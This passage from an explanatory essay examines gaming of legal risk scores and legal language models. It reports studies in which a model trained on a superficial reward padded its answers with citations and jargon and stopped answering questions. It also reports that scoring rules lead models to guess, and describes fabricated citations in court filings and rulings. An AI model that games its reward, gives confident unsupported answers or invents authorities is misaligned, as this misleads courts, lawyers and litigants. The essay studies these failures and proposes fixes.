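The dispute reached court in 2020. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the plaintiffs claimed that ICE's New York office had an unannounced policy of detaining virtually everyone it arrested. They alleged that the office released nearly half of low-risk people in 2013 and 2014 but only about 2 per cent between mid-2017 and September 2019. The government denied that such a policy existed. The judge granted a preliminary injunction ordering the office to return to individual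 assessments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The injunction did not finally settle the facts, and Nguyen reports that the case later ended in a settlement guaranteeing a fair release assessment.

### When is a lower score gaming?

Defendants have little room to game a tool like the PSA, which uses only age and criminal record and requires no interview. One of the few ways they can keep their scores low is to attend hearings, which is what the court wants. COMPAS gives them more opportunity because they answer a questionnaire about matters such as work. Published evidence that defendants lie to improve their scores is limited, but this doesn't prove that they are honest, because a successful lie goes undetected unless somebody checks the answer.

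Prisoners can do more to change their scores, and the authorities encourage many of these changes. Cyphert's *Reprogramming Recidivism* describes PATTERN, a tool for federal prisons that the government developed under the First Step Act of 2018 and released in 2019. PATTERN helps determine who is eligible for early release. It includes fixed facts such as criminal history, but also things prisoners can change, such as their disciplinary record and the programmes they complete. A prisoner may therefore take a course to lower the score. The course might also make the prisoner less likely to reoffend, in which case the lower score reflects real reform.

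Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference precisely. Let Y be the outcome an authority wants, such as staying out of crime, and let f be its scoring rule. The improvement that the rule produces is

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before they respond.

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, even if everyone's score gets better. The paper's example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source code. If writing such code builds skill, contributing more makes applicants better engineers. If skilled people merely tend to write more of it, contributing more makes applicants look better without improving their skill.

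An invented prison with 1,000 inmates shows why ordinary records cannot settle the matter. At first, 300 prisoners take a course and 30 per cent of them reoffend, compared with 50 per cent of the 700 who don't. The prison then counts the course towards early release, and 300 more prisoners enrol. Before the incentive, the records look the same whether the course works or simply attracts people who were less likely to reoffend anyway:

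| | If the course works | If it attracts lower-risk people |
|---|---|---|
| Before: reoffenders among those who take it | 90 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Before: reoffenders among the rest | 350 of 700 | 350 of 700 |
| After: reoffenders among those who take it | 180 of 600 | 240 of 600 |
| After: reoffenders among the rest | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Total reoffenders after the incentive | 380 | 440 |

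The 300 new participants get lower scores whether or not the course works. If it works, 60 fewer people reoffend and the score stays accurate. If it doesn't, the number of reoffenders stays at 440, and taking the course becomes a weaker sign of low risk.

One might think that the authority could avoid gaming by scoring only things that really reduce crime. Miller and colleagues show that this rule is too simple, because the result also depends on how costly each change is. In a prison version of their example, treatment for addiction improves a prisoner's behaviour, better behaviour leads to a cleaner disciplinary record, and the score counts only the record. The prisoner can change treatment by a and the record by b, at a cost of

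½(1.25a² + 2cab + 1.25b²).

The number c captures how the two changes affect each other's cost. If treatment makes it easier to keep a clean record, c is negative. If hiding misconduct takes time and effort away from treatment, c is positive. The prisoner chooses a and b to make b minus the cost as large as possible:

| | c = −0.75 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in treatment | 0.75 | −0.75 |
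| Change in the score | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Change in behaviour | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The score improves by the same amount in both columns, but in the second the prisoner's behaviour gets worse.

Miller and colleagues also prove that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering what causes what. Their argument is roughly that a method which either finds such a rule or shows that none exists, however hard each feature is to change, could also be used to identify causes. A researcher could apply it on the assumption that prisoners can change only whether they take a course. If the method finds a rule that reduces reoffending, the course must affect reoffending, and if none exists, the course does not. Repeating this for other features would reveal the causal structure.

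A prison may still be able to tell reform from gaming, but the proof means that it needs more than accurate prediction. A lottery for places on a course would provide the missing evidence. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes learning from people's responses to the score itself. The decision-maker starts without knowing which features matter and uses strategic behaviour to find out. This would be slow in prisons, where each round of learning might take years of follow-up, and some people would serve longer sentences because of a mistaken rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that methods of this kind also need assumptions about the causal structure.

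Calling something gaming can also imply a moral judgement that the definition doesn't support. A prisoner who takes a useless course to get home sooner has followed the rules. The authority chose to reward the course, so it is responsible for checking whether the course works.

### Secrecy and the right to contest a score

An authority that fears gaming may want to keep its formula secret, but secrecy can make its scores harder to challenge. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant whose judge cited his COMPAS scores, argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company treated its weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check his own answers and the public records used to calculate the scores. It also required sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to include a warning for judges about the tool's limits.

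A defendant who checked the inputs could find a wrong conviction date, but not an unreasonable weight or a formula that differs from the company's documentation, as Rudin and colleagues suspected of COMPAS. The secrecy also does little to prevent lying, because people who answer the questionnaire can guess without knowing the weights that having a job looks better than having none.

Secrecy is more useful when the best answer isn't obvious, but lawyers who handle many cases may still work out which answers help, and a defendant without such a lawyer cannot. *Gaming Helps!* cites research showing that unequal ability to game a model leads to unfair outcomes, and that making a model robust against gaming can force even qualified people to spend effort on changing how they appear to the model.

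Secrecy about the immigration tool may have stopped some detainees from tailoring their answers, but it also made it harder for them to learn that ICE had changed the tool. ICE did not publish the formula, and Evans and Koulish obtained it only after freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. Accounts conflict even over which options the tool had. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a statement that the tool could still make recommendations on bond after the release option was removed, but The Intercept (2020) reports that government data showed the bond option had disappeared in 2015.

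Chugh (2022) argues that risk tools can improve due process for immigrants in detention. That seems possible if detainees can see the reasons for their scores and dispute them. Evans and Koulish similarly want immigration judges, advocates and detainees to be able to review and contest the tool's assessments.

For most legal scores, publishing the formula and checking the answers seems better than keeping the formula secret. The PSA's points are public, and a defendant who knows them still can't change his age or erase a conviction. If a tool relies on claims about work or housing, the court can ask for a payslip or tenancy agreement, though it should allow other evidence from people with informal jobs. If a company has a genuine commercial secret, a judge could let the defence's expert examine the formula under a confidentiality order. The authority should also publish each change to the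 formula, its thresholds and possible recommendations, with the date and reason.

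## Why do legal language models produce text that looks right and is not?

A prisoner might take a useless course because he knows it will lower his score. Training can push a language model towards high-scoring text in much the same way, even if nobody involved wants to mislead a court.

### Rewards and legal quality

After a model has learned to predict text, it writes several responses to the same question. A formula or a second model gives each response a score, called the reward, and the training software makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

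A good reward for legal work is hard to design because checking the quality of that work takes a lot of effort. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a real citation isn't enough to make a legal claim reliable. The source must support that claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case. Suppose a tenant in Ohio asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and a model cites a real case in which a tenant won. The case is little help if the court was in Texas, if a higher court reversed it, or if the quoted passage only summarises the tenant's argument. A program can count citations almost instantly, but somebody has to read the case to find these problems.

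Human graders only partly solve this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that graders often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward based on their ratings can favour confident fabrication. Other failures are hard to see even on a careful reading. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

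### Training a model to look like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a deliberately superficial reward to see what it would do to a legal model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters, to maximise

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three. The reward does not measure whether the response is correct.

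The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, and covered jurisdiction, evidence, contract clauses and judicial ethics. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". No response could exceed 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 190 words. For each of 476 training questions, the model wrote eight responses at a time, and the software made those with above-average rewards more likely. Sahoo and Shenk then tested it on 320 other questions. The counts in the first three rows follow from their published rates:

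| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 12 |
| No properly formatted answer | 32 | 285 |
| Accuracy on all 320 questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
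| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while correctness stayed flat. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and on nine of them it fell to zero.

Nearly all the lost accuracy came from missing answers. A larger share of the answers the model did give were right, but 35 answers are too few to show that it reasoned better than before, or even as well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on those answers runs from 49 to 79 per cent, and on a smaller set of 84 questions the trained model gave five answers, of which only one was right. The model also had little ability to lose, since 55.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin.

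Before training, the model answered one question about a consumer contract with only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about what happens when part of a contract is invalid and never answered the question. Neither response contained citations or jargon. Sahoo and Shenk put the reward for a bare "Answer: Yes" at about −1.1, and their other figures imply a higher reward, about −0.2, for the long non-answer.

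Sahoo and Shenk had also built a warning score to detect empty legal style. The score depended almost entirely on length, so after training it was close to its maximum for nearly every response and could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Detecting this kind of failure requires a measure that the reward doesn't also push up.

### Did the model refuse, or run out of space?

Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations for the missing answers, but their data can't distinguish between them. One is that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer, which they call the "Saul Goodman effect", after a television lawyer. They support this explanation with a short proof that if a response's citations, jargon and length don't depend on whether it contains an answer, leaving the answer out carries no penalty.

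However, under the same assumption, including an answer does not lower the reward either. The proof therefore shows that refusing is one of the best strategies under this reward, but a long response that ends in "Answer: Yes" scores just as well. Refusing scores higher only than very short answers, like the one about the contract.

The other explanation is that the responses were cut off before the answer. They grew from an average of 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, far more than fit in 256 tokens. Since the answer was supposed to come last, a model that filled the available space never reached it. This seems the likelier explanation for most of the missing answers, though the model could also have learned to avoid answering.

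Sahoo and Shenk suggest testing the trained model again with a higher token limit. If the share of answered questions returns to around 90 per cent, the model had run out of space. If it stays near 11 per cent, the model probably learned not to answer. The result could be hard to interpret if the model rambles, because training neither rewarded nor discouraged anything after the 256th token.

An easier check would use the existing responses. Some may have ended before reaching the length limit. If those also lack an answer, the limit cannot be the reason. The researchers could also retrain the model to give the answer first and stop rewarding length beyond 150 words. If answers still disappeared, that would be strong evidence of a learned refusal.

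The experiment used one small model, one random seed and one set of weights. The reward was artificial, and Sahoo and Shenk did not test a deployed legal product. A company that also rewards correct answers should not expect a collapse of this size.

### Two variants in one experiment

Sahoo and Shenk cite Goodhart's law but do not use the four variants, so this classification is an inference. Good legal answers are often long because they explain their reasons, but an answer can be made longer without adding reasons. Merely choosing the longest of several finished answers would be regressional Goodhart, as in Gao and colleagues' example of length. Causal Goodhart fits better here because training also changes the model that writes the next responses.

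The token limit adds an extremal failure. A response can grow longer and still have room for an answer until it reaches the limit. The untrained model's average response was well short of that point, so its ordinary output would have given little warning of this change of regime. If a higher limit restores the answers, the extremal label explains most of the lost accuracy; otherwise, the causal label fits better.

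One objection is that training had no link between proxy and goal to break, since the correlation between the reward and correctness was close to zero throughout. Even before training, responses with higher warning scores were slightly less likely to be right, so legal style was a poor guide to this model's accuracy from the beginning. Legal style is a plausible proxy only because people associate citations and formal language with competent lawyers, and the experiment did not measure how far that is true. The objection holds for correctness, but training plainly did break the model's habit of answering the question.

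### Why models guess

Fabricated citations are almost the opposite problem, because the model gives a definite answer when it should not. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the errors begin in the first stage of training, even if every document in the training data is true. They compare writing with the easier task of sorting plausible statements into true and false. If false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, then

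share of generated statements that are false ≥ about 2 × error rate in sorting.

Telling true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Case citations have the same weakness. *Bowers v. Hardwick* begins on page 186 of volume 478 of the US Reports, and no one could work that out from the dispute itself. But the format is always the same. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks these cases, makes this point in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A model can easily follow the format and fill it with a case that doesn't exist.

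Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others:

| Scoring rule | Model guesses on the other 20 | Model says "I don't know" |
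|---|---|---|
| Correct 1, wrong 0 | 86 | 80 |
| Correct 1, wrong −9 | −40 | 80 |

Under the first rule, guessing adds six points and 14 false statements. In a legal brief, those could be 14 false citations. The second rule makes guessing a bad strategy. In general, if a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

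which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of nine corresponds to a threshold of 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the question. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave only partial credit.

Both failures come from giving different outcomes the same reward. Ordinary test scoring gives a wrong answer the same score as a missing one, so the model may as well guess. Under Sahoo and Shenk's reward, the model loses nothing by leaving out a correct answer. Penalising wrong answers would discourage guessing, but in their experiment it would have increased the incentive to leave answers out unless correct answers were also rewarded.

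*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested how models behave when the right legal authority is missing. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. They were mostly cheap models running with little reasoning, so the strongest systems may do better.

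A reader often can't tell which answers are guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a test in which models expressed no doubt in 75 per cent of their wrong answers. The models hedged more when they were wrong, but 40 per cent of their unhedged answers were wrong.

These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument but don't establish that test scoring is the cause. Establishing that would require comparing two copies of one model, trained identically except for the penalty on wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of later training have reduced hallucinations, so they claim that scoring slows progress and may sometimes reverse it. Their peer-reviewed analysis has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI, which employs most of the authors, says hallucinations are not inevitable,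 because a model can decline to answer.

### How often legal tools make mistakes

Many legal research products use retrieval, which means that the software first searches a legal database and then gives the model the documents it finds. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The first two rows of the table are history, because developers have since replaced or changed those systems:

| Systems tested | Year published | Error rate |
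|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, on questions about federal cases | 2024 | 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) |
| Commercial legal research products with retrieval | 2025 | 17% to 33% |
| Eight retrieval systems built by researchers | 2026 | 8% to 48% |

The chatbot figures are from a study by Dahl and colleagues, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The commercial product figures are from Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPT-4 without a legal database had an error rate of 43 per cent in the same comparison, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The three studies used different questions and definitions of error, so the table does not show a trend.

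Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report the newest figures in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested combinations of search methods and models on European data protection law and a national civil code, and counted an answer as faulty if their evidence contradicted or did not support at least one of its claims. Long answers have more chances to fail on this measure. One system built on GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on data protection law. Only 1.5 per cent of its claims were faulty, but 20 per cent of its answers contained at least one faulty claim.

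These results are approximate. On the civil code, several systems have a higher error rate when Das and colleagues count only contradicted claims than when they count unsupported claims too. That should be impossible if both counts relied on the same judgements. The researchers also tested no commercial products, so their results don't measure the reliability of the tools lawyers now buy.

### Fabricated citations in court

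Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Hicks says most cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

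The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 in total, although he may add more cases later. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall.

The fall is encouraging, especially as more lawyers are using AI, but better models may not fully explain it. Demir cites a study in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully now that courts punish them. We can't determine the cause from the database, because it doesn't record how many filings involved AI and contained no errors.

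It also misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Subtler errors are probably the most likely to be missed, because opposing lawyers can find an invented case with a quick search but have to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the claim. When Demir consulted the database, 933 of its 2,203 cases involved a real authority that did not support the claim.

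### Errors in judges' rulings

Courts have made these mistakes too. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, including quotations that did not appear in the sources. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

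Similar cases followed in 2026. According to Charlotin's database, both the prosecutor and the judge used AI in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case. The state's Supreme Court found two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and sent *Payne* back to the trial court. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. In India, a party alleged that a company law tribunal had cited invented Supreme Court judgments, but the database marks the use of AI there as unconfirmed.

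An error in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief. The ruling binds the parties unless somebody challenges it, and other lawyers may cite it. A search will confirm that the ruling is real even if it relies on a case that doesn't exist.

### Goodhart effect or poor checking?

Most of the court cases look like ordinary error followed by poor checking. In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The lawyer's failure to read the filing is enough to explain why they were missed, without Goodhart's law.

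The withdrawn federal rulings seem to be the same kind of failure. Polished prose with exact citations used to be fairly good evidence that the writer had read the cases, and a busy judge might reasonably have relied on it. Language models have made that evidence much weaker. It weakened because a new technology changed the conditions, as happens when a risk tool is used on an unfamiliar population, and not because courts selected the most polished drafts.

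A Goodhart effect is more plausible earlier, when developers train the models. The errors that Kalai and colleagues trace to the first stage of training are ordinary prediction errors, which are at most regressional Goodhart. If a developer then trains a model for high test scores and it learns to guess, its score rises without any gain in knowledge, which is causal Goodhart. It could also be adversarial Goodhart if the test's designer wants reliable models and the developer only wants a high ranking. The court cases don't provide evidence about this, because a filing doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

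A lawyer who files the most impressive of several drafts adds the same kind of pressure. Choosing drafts this way favours those with invented cases, because a model can invent a perfect precedent more easily than it can find one.

### Database checks and better rewards

The simplest remedy is to look up every citation before filing. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. This catches invented cases, but somebody still has to read the real ones to check that they support the claim. Checking whether a later court overturned a case requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each case.

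Checking only the form of a citation is almost useless. Sahoo and Shenk's software extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the smaller test set, and all 12 passed a check of their form, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* looks like a garbled *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some of the names may be real case names that the software cut short, so they may not all be fabrications.

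Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding only citations that exist in a database. This would remove the incentive to invent cases, but a model could still earn the reward by citing real cases that have nothing to do with the question. That would replace an easily detected error with one that is harder to find. The reward should therefore also depend on whether the case supports the claim.

They also propose rewarding correct answers. In their experiment, a bare correct answer earned about two points less than the average response late in training, so the reward would have to exceed two points to make short answers competitive. A much smaller reward would be enough to make the model leave room for an answer in a long response. Their figures imply that each extra word earned only about 0.0045 points, so the model would lose 0.045 points by stopping ten words early, and none if it were asked for the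 answer first. The 0.5-point penalty they suggest for a missing answer is more than ten times the loss from stopping early.

A reward for "I don't know" needs similar care. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that give a fixed amount b for a response nobody can check and an amount r for an answer that passes a check. If the model's answers pass with probability p, trying to answer gets a higher reward on average when pr > b. One of their models was right on 70 per cent of the school maths problems it answered, so if a correct answer is worth one point, giving that model more than 0.7 for "I don't know" could teach it to stop trying. In their experiments on logic, code and maths, no run with pr above b ended with the model no longer trying to answer.

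Rewarding checkable answers too heavily also caused harm. When pr was three times b, two small code models labeled about half of correct programs faulty. A legal model trained this way might cite a case even when no relevant authority exists. The right balance depends on how often the model succeeds, so a developer would have to adjust the rewards during training.

A second model can help after training. Demir tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The number of wrong citations halved when Demir accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if a decision model agreed. This check creates extra work for lawyers. The most cautious decision model chose "none of these" for 26 per cent of the questions that did have a correct holding.

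All these methods for rewarding correct answers work best when somebody knows the right answer, as with LegalBench's yes-or-no questions. For a full brief, a developer can verify the citations and quotations automatically, but needs experienced lawyers to judge whether the argument is sound and whether the brief leaves out a better one.

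## How much do risk tools change what judges decide?

A bail or sentencing score exerts pressure only through the decisions it changes, unlike the training of a language model. The rate at which judges agree with the tool is a poor measure of that pressure, because they might have made the same decisions without it. In Utah, for example, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 48 per cent of cases when they could see it and 42 per cent when they could not.

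Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They describe a laboratory experiment in which people changed only 7 per cent of their predictions after receiving an algorithm's advice. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a risk tool. They call this reduction small, but a court that would otherwise lock up 40 of every 100 people would lock up about 30. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a risk tool may well be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways at the same time.

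### Kentucky's recommendations

In June 2011, a Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson was the first to study its effects, by tracking outcomes before and after the change. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates forecasts from recommendations, which courts usually introduce together. Before the law, pretrial officers already phoned judges to tell them whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law did not change these forecasts, but it added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk.

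Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group because they received no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share of lower-risk defendants who avoided money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Albright also compared only defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. For them, the increase was around 50 per cent according to the March 2024 version of the paper, but 30 to 40 per cent according to Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website.

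This is a large effect for a recommendation that gave judges no new information about risk, but many judges rejected it. About 90 per cent of defendants had low or moderate scores, and only 32 per cent of all defendants had avoided money bail before the law. These figures imply that judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. To override the recommendation, they only had to say a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

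The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that such reforms had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia. That is compatible with Albright's result, because some people who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

Individual judges in the two states also varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. A judge who nearly always follows the score exposes defendants to nearly all of its errors, even if the statewide effect is small. In Kentucky, judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright found that the recommendation therefore widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

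### Virginia, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but they detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which counts against the fear that they would gradually stop thinking for themselves.

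Judges departed from the tool's advice systematically. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment were all associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants got longer ones. Some of these departures may be legitimate, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. A judge might, for instance, think a young offender less blameworthy even if young people are more likely to reoffend.

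Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly, which is close to what the legislature wanted. But they assumed that the people judges chose to imprison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, and a Goodhart effect could make that assumption false.

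The first randomised field trial of the PSA covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it, and this held across gender and race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice.

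That seems right, but we can learn little from a null result about whether the PSA's advice was good. If half the cases were in each group and about 30 per cent of defendants were rearrested, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. Suppose the PSA changed one decision in ten, and each change raised the chance of rearrest by 20 points. The overall rate would rise by only two points, and the trial could easily miss a rise or fall of that size.

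In a separate analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the pretrial decisions of judges working alone with the PSA's recommendations. The recommendations were wrong more often than the judges and would have led to cash bail too often. But in Utah, the judges were much harsher than the PSA. So overriding the tool can help defendants in one county and hurt them in another, depending on whether the judge or the tool is harsher.

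Pruss (2023) found judges in Pennsylvania who ignored the state's sentencing tool. Albright cites this study among ethnographic studies that found a "decoupling" between how people are supposed to use algorithms and how they do use them. A tool that a judge ignores cannot cause a Goodhart effect through that judge's sentences.

### Do overrides protect defendants?

Overrides can be a useful safeguard because they weaken the pressure on an imperfect score, but how useful they are depends on which people the judges choose instead.

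In the earlier example of 10,000 defendants, the 500 with the highest scores averaged 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only 1.03 in true risk. Suppose the tool recommends detaining those 500, but judges release 150 of them at random and detain 150 others at random. The detained group's average score falls to 1.41 and its average true risk to 0.71. The gap between score and risk narrows from 1.03 to 0.71, so the regressional effect is smaller. But the court detains as many people as before, and they are less dangerous on average, because the random choices removed some of the score's useful information along with its error.

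Well-informed overrides would be much better. If judges could see true risk and released the 150 safest people in the original group, the remaining 350 would have an average true risk of about 1.5.

Evidence on bail suggests that few judges improve on an algorithm by overriding it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to measure the accuracy of overrides even though nobody observes what detained people would have done if released. The data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report that the other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and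 fairness. The sample included 62 judges, so this group contained about six people.

The successful judges seem to have paid attention to different facts. They were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say did not predict misconduct particularly well. They also describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which misconduct mostly meant missing court. Judges in that study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent.

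One objection is that researchers have to judge overrides by recorded misconduct. Suppose a judge releases a defendant against the tool's recommendation because police make unusually many arrests in his neighbourhood. If police then arrest him for something they would have ignored elsewhere, the release is counted as a mistake, though the judge may have been right about crime and wrong only about arrest, the proxy for it. But this objection does not easily explain the emphasis on out-of-state addresses, and label bias affects missed hearings less than arrests.

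Judges also know things the data do not contain. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, they searched for all the simple decision rules that reproduced the magistrate's decisions well. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions didn't fit any of these rules. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of those decisions, and in every one they found a data error, a charge from outside the county or a case detail missing from the database.

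A tool that used the same database would have the same gaps, so the finding is a good argument for letting a person correct the inputs, even though these magistrates were not overriding a tool. It doesn't show that their decisions were right, since a fact can explain a decision without justifying it. Their judgement also varied a great deal. Given similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. In cases involving people aged 24 or younger, one pair disagreed 94 per cent of the time.

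### How overrides can hide a bad forecast

Even good overrides can make a tool look better than it is. In an earlier example, 20 of the 100 people with low scores had a 30 per cent chance of reoffending instead of 10 per cent, because of threats in the courtroom that the formula left out. If judges notice the threats and detain all 20, the tool's forecast of 10 per cent looks exactly right. If they detain only 10 of them, the reoffending rate among released people rises to 12 per cent.

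A developer who tests the tool while judges are alert will find nothing wrong with it. The problem appears only if judges begin to trust the tool, perhaps because it tested well. A county could look for the problem sooner by comparing judges who often override the tool with judges who rarely do. If cases are assigned to them more or less at random, and people with the same low score reoffend more often when released by judges who rarely override, then the judges who often override are probably noticing something that the formula leaves out.

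### What would a binding recommendation do?

Albright suggests that Kentucky's recommendation worked by changing who would take the blame. A judge who releases someone on the legislature's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. Going against advice exposes an official to more blame. The Milwaukee district attorney, for example, faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

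In a simplified version of Albright's model, everyone given money bail stays in jail. Let d be the cost to the judge of detaining someone, and m the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. We can add a cost e for departing from a recommendation to release, such as the time it takes to write down reasons. The judge then sets money bail if the person's risk is above

(d + e)/m.

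Suppose that d is 1 and m is 5, and that a recommendation to release lowers m to 4 because the judge gets less of the blame. The last column applies the rule to the 100 people with low scores:

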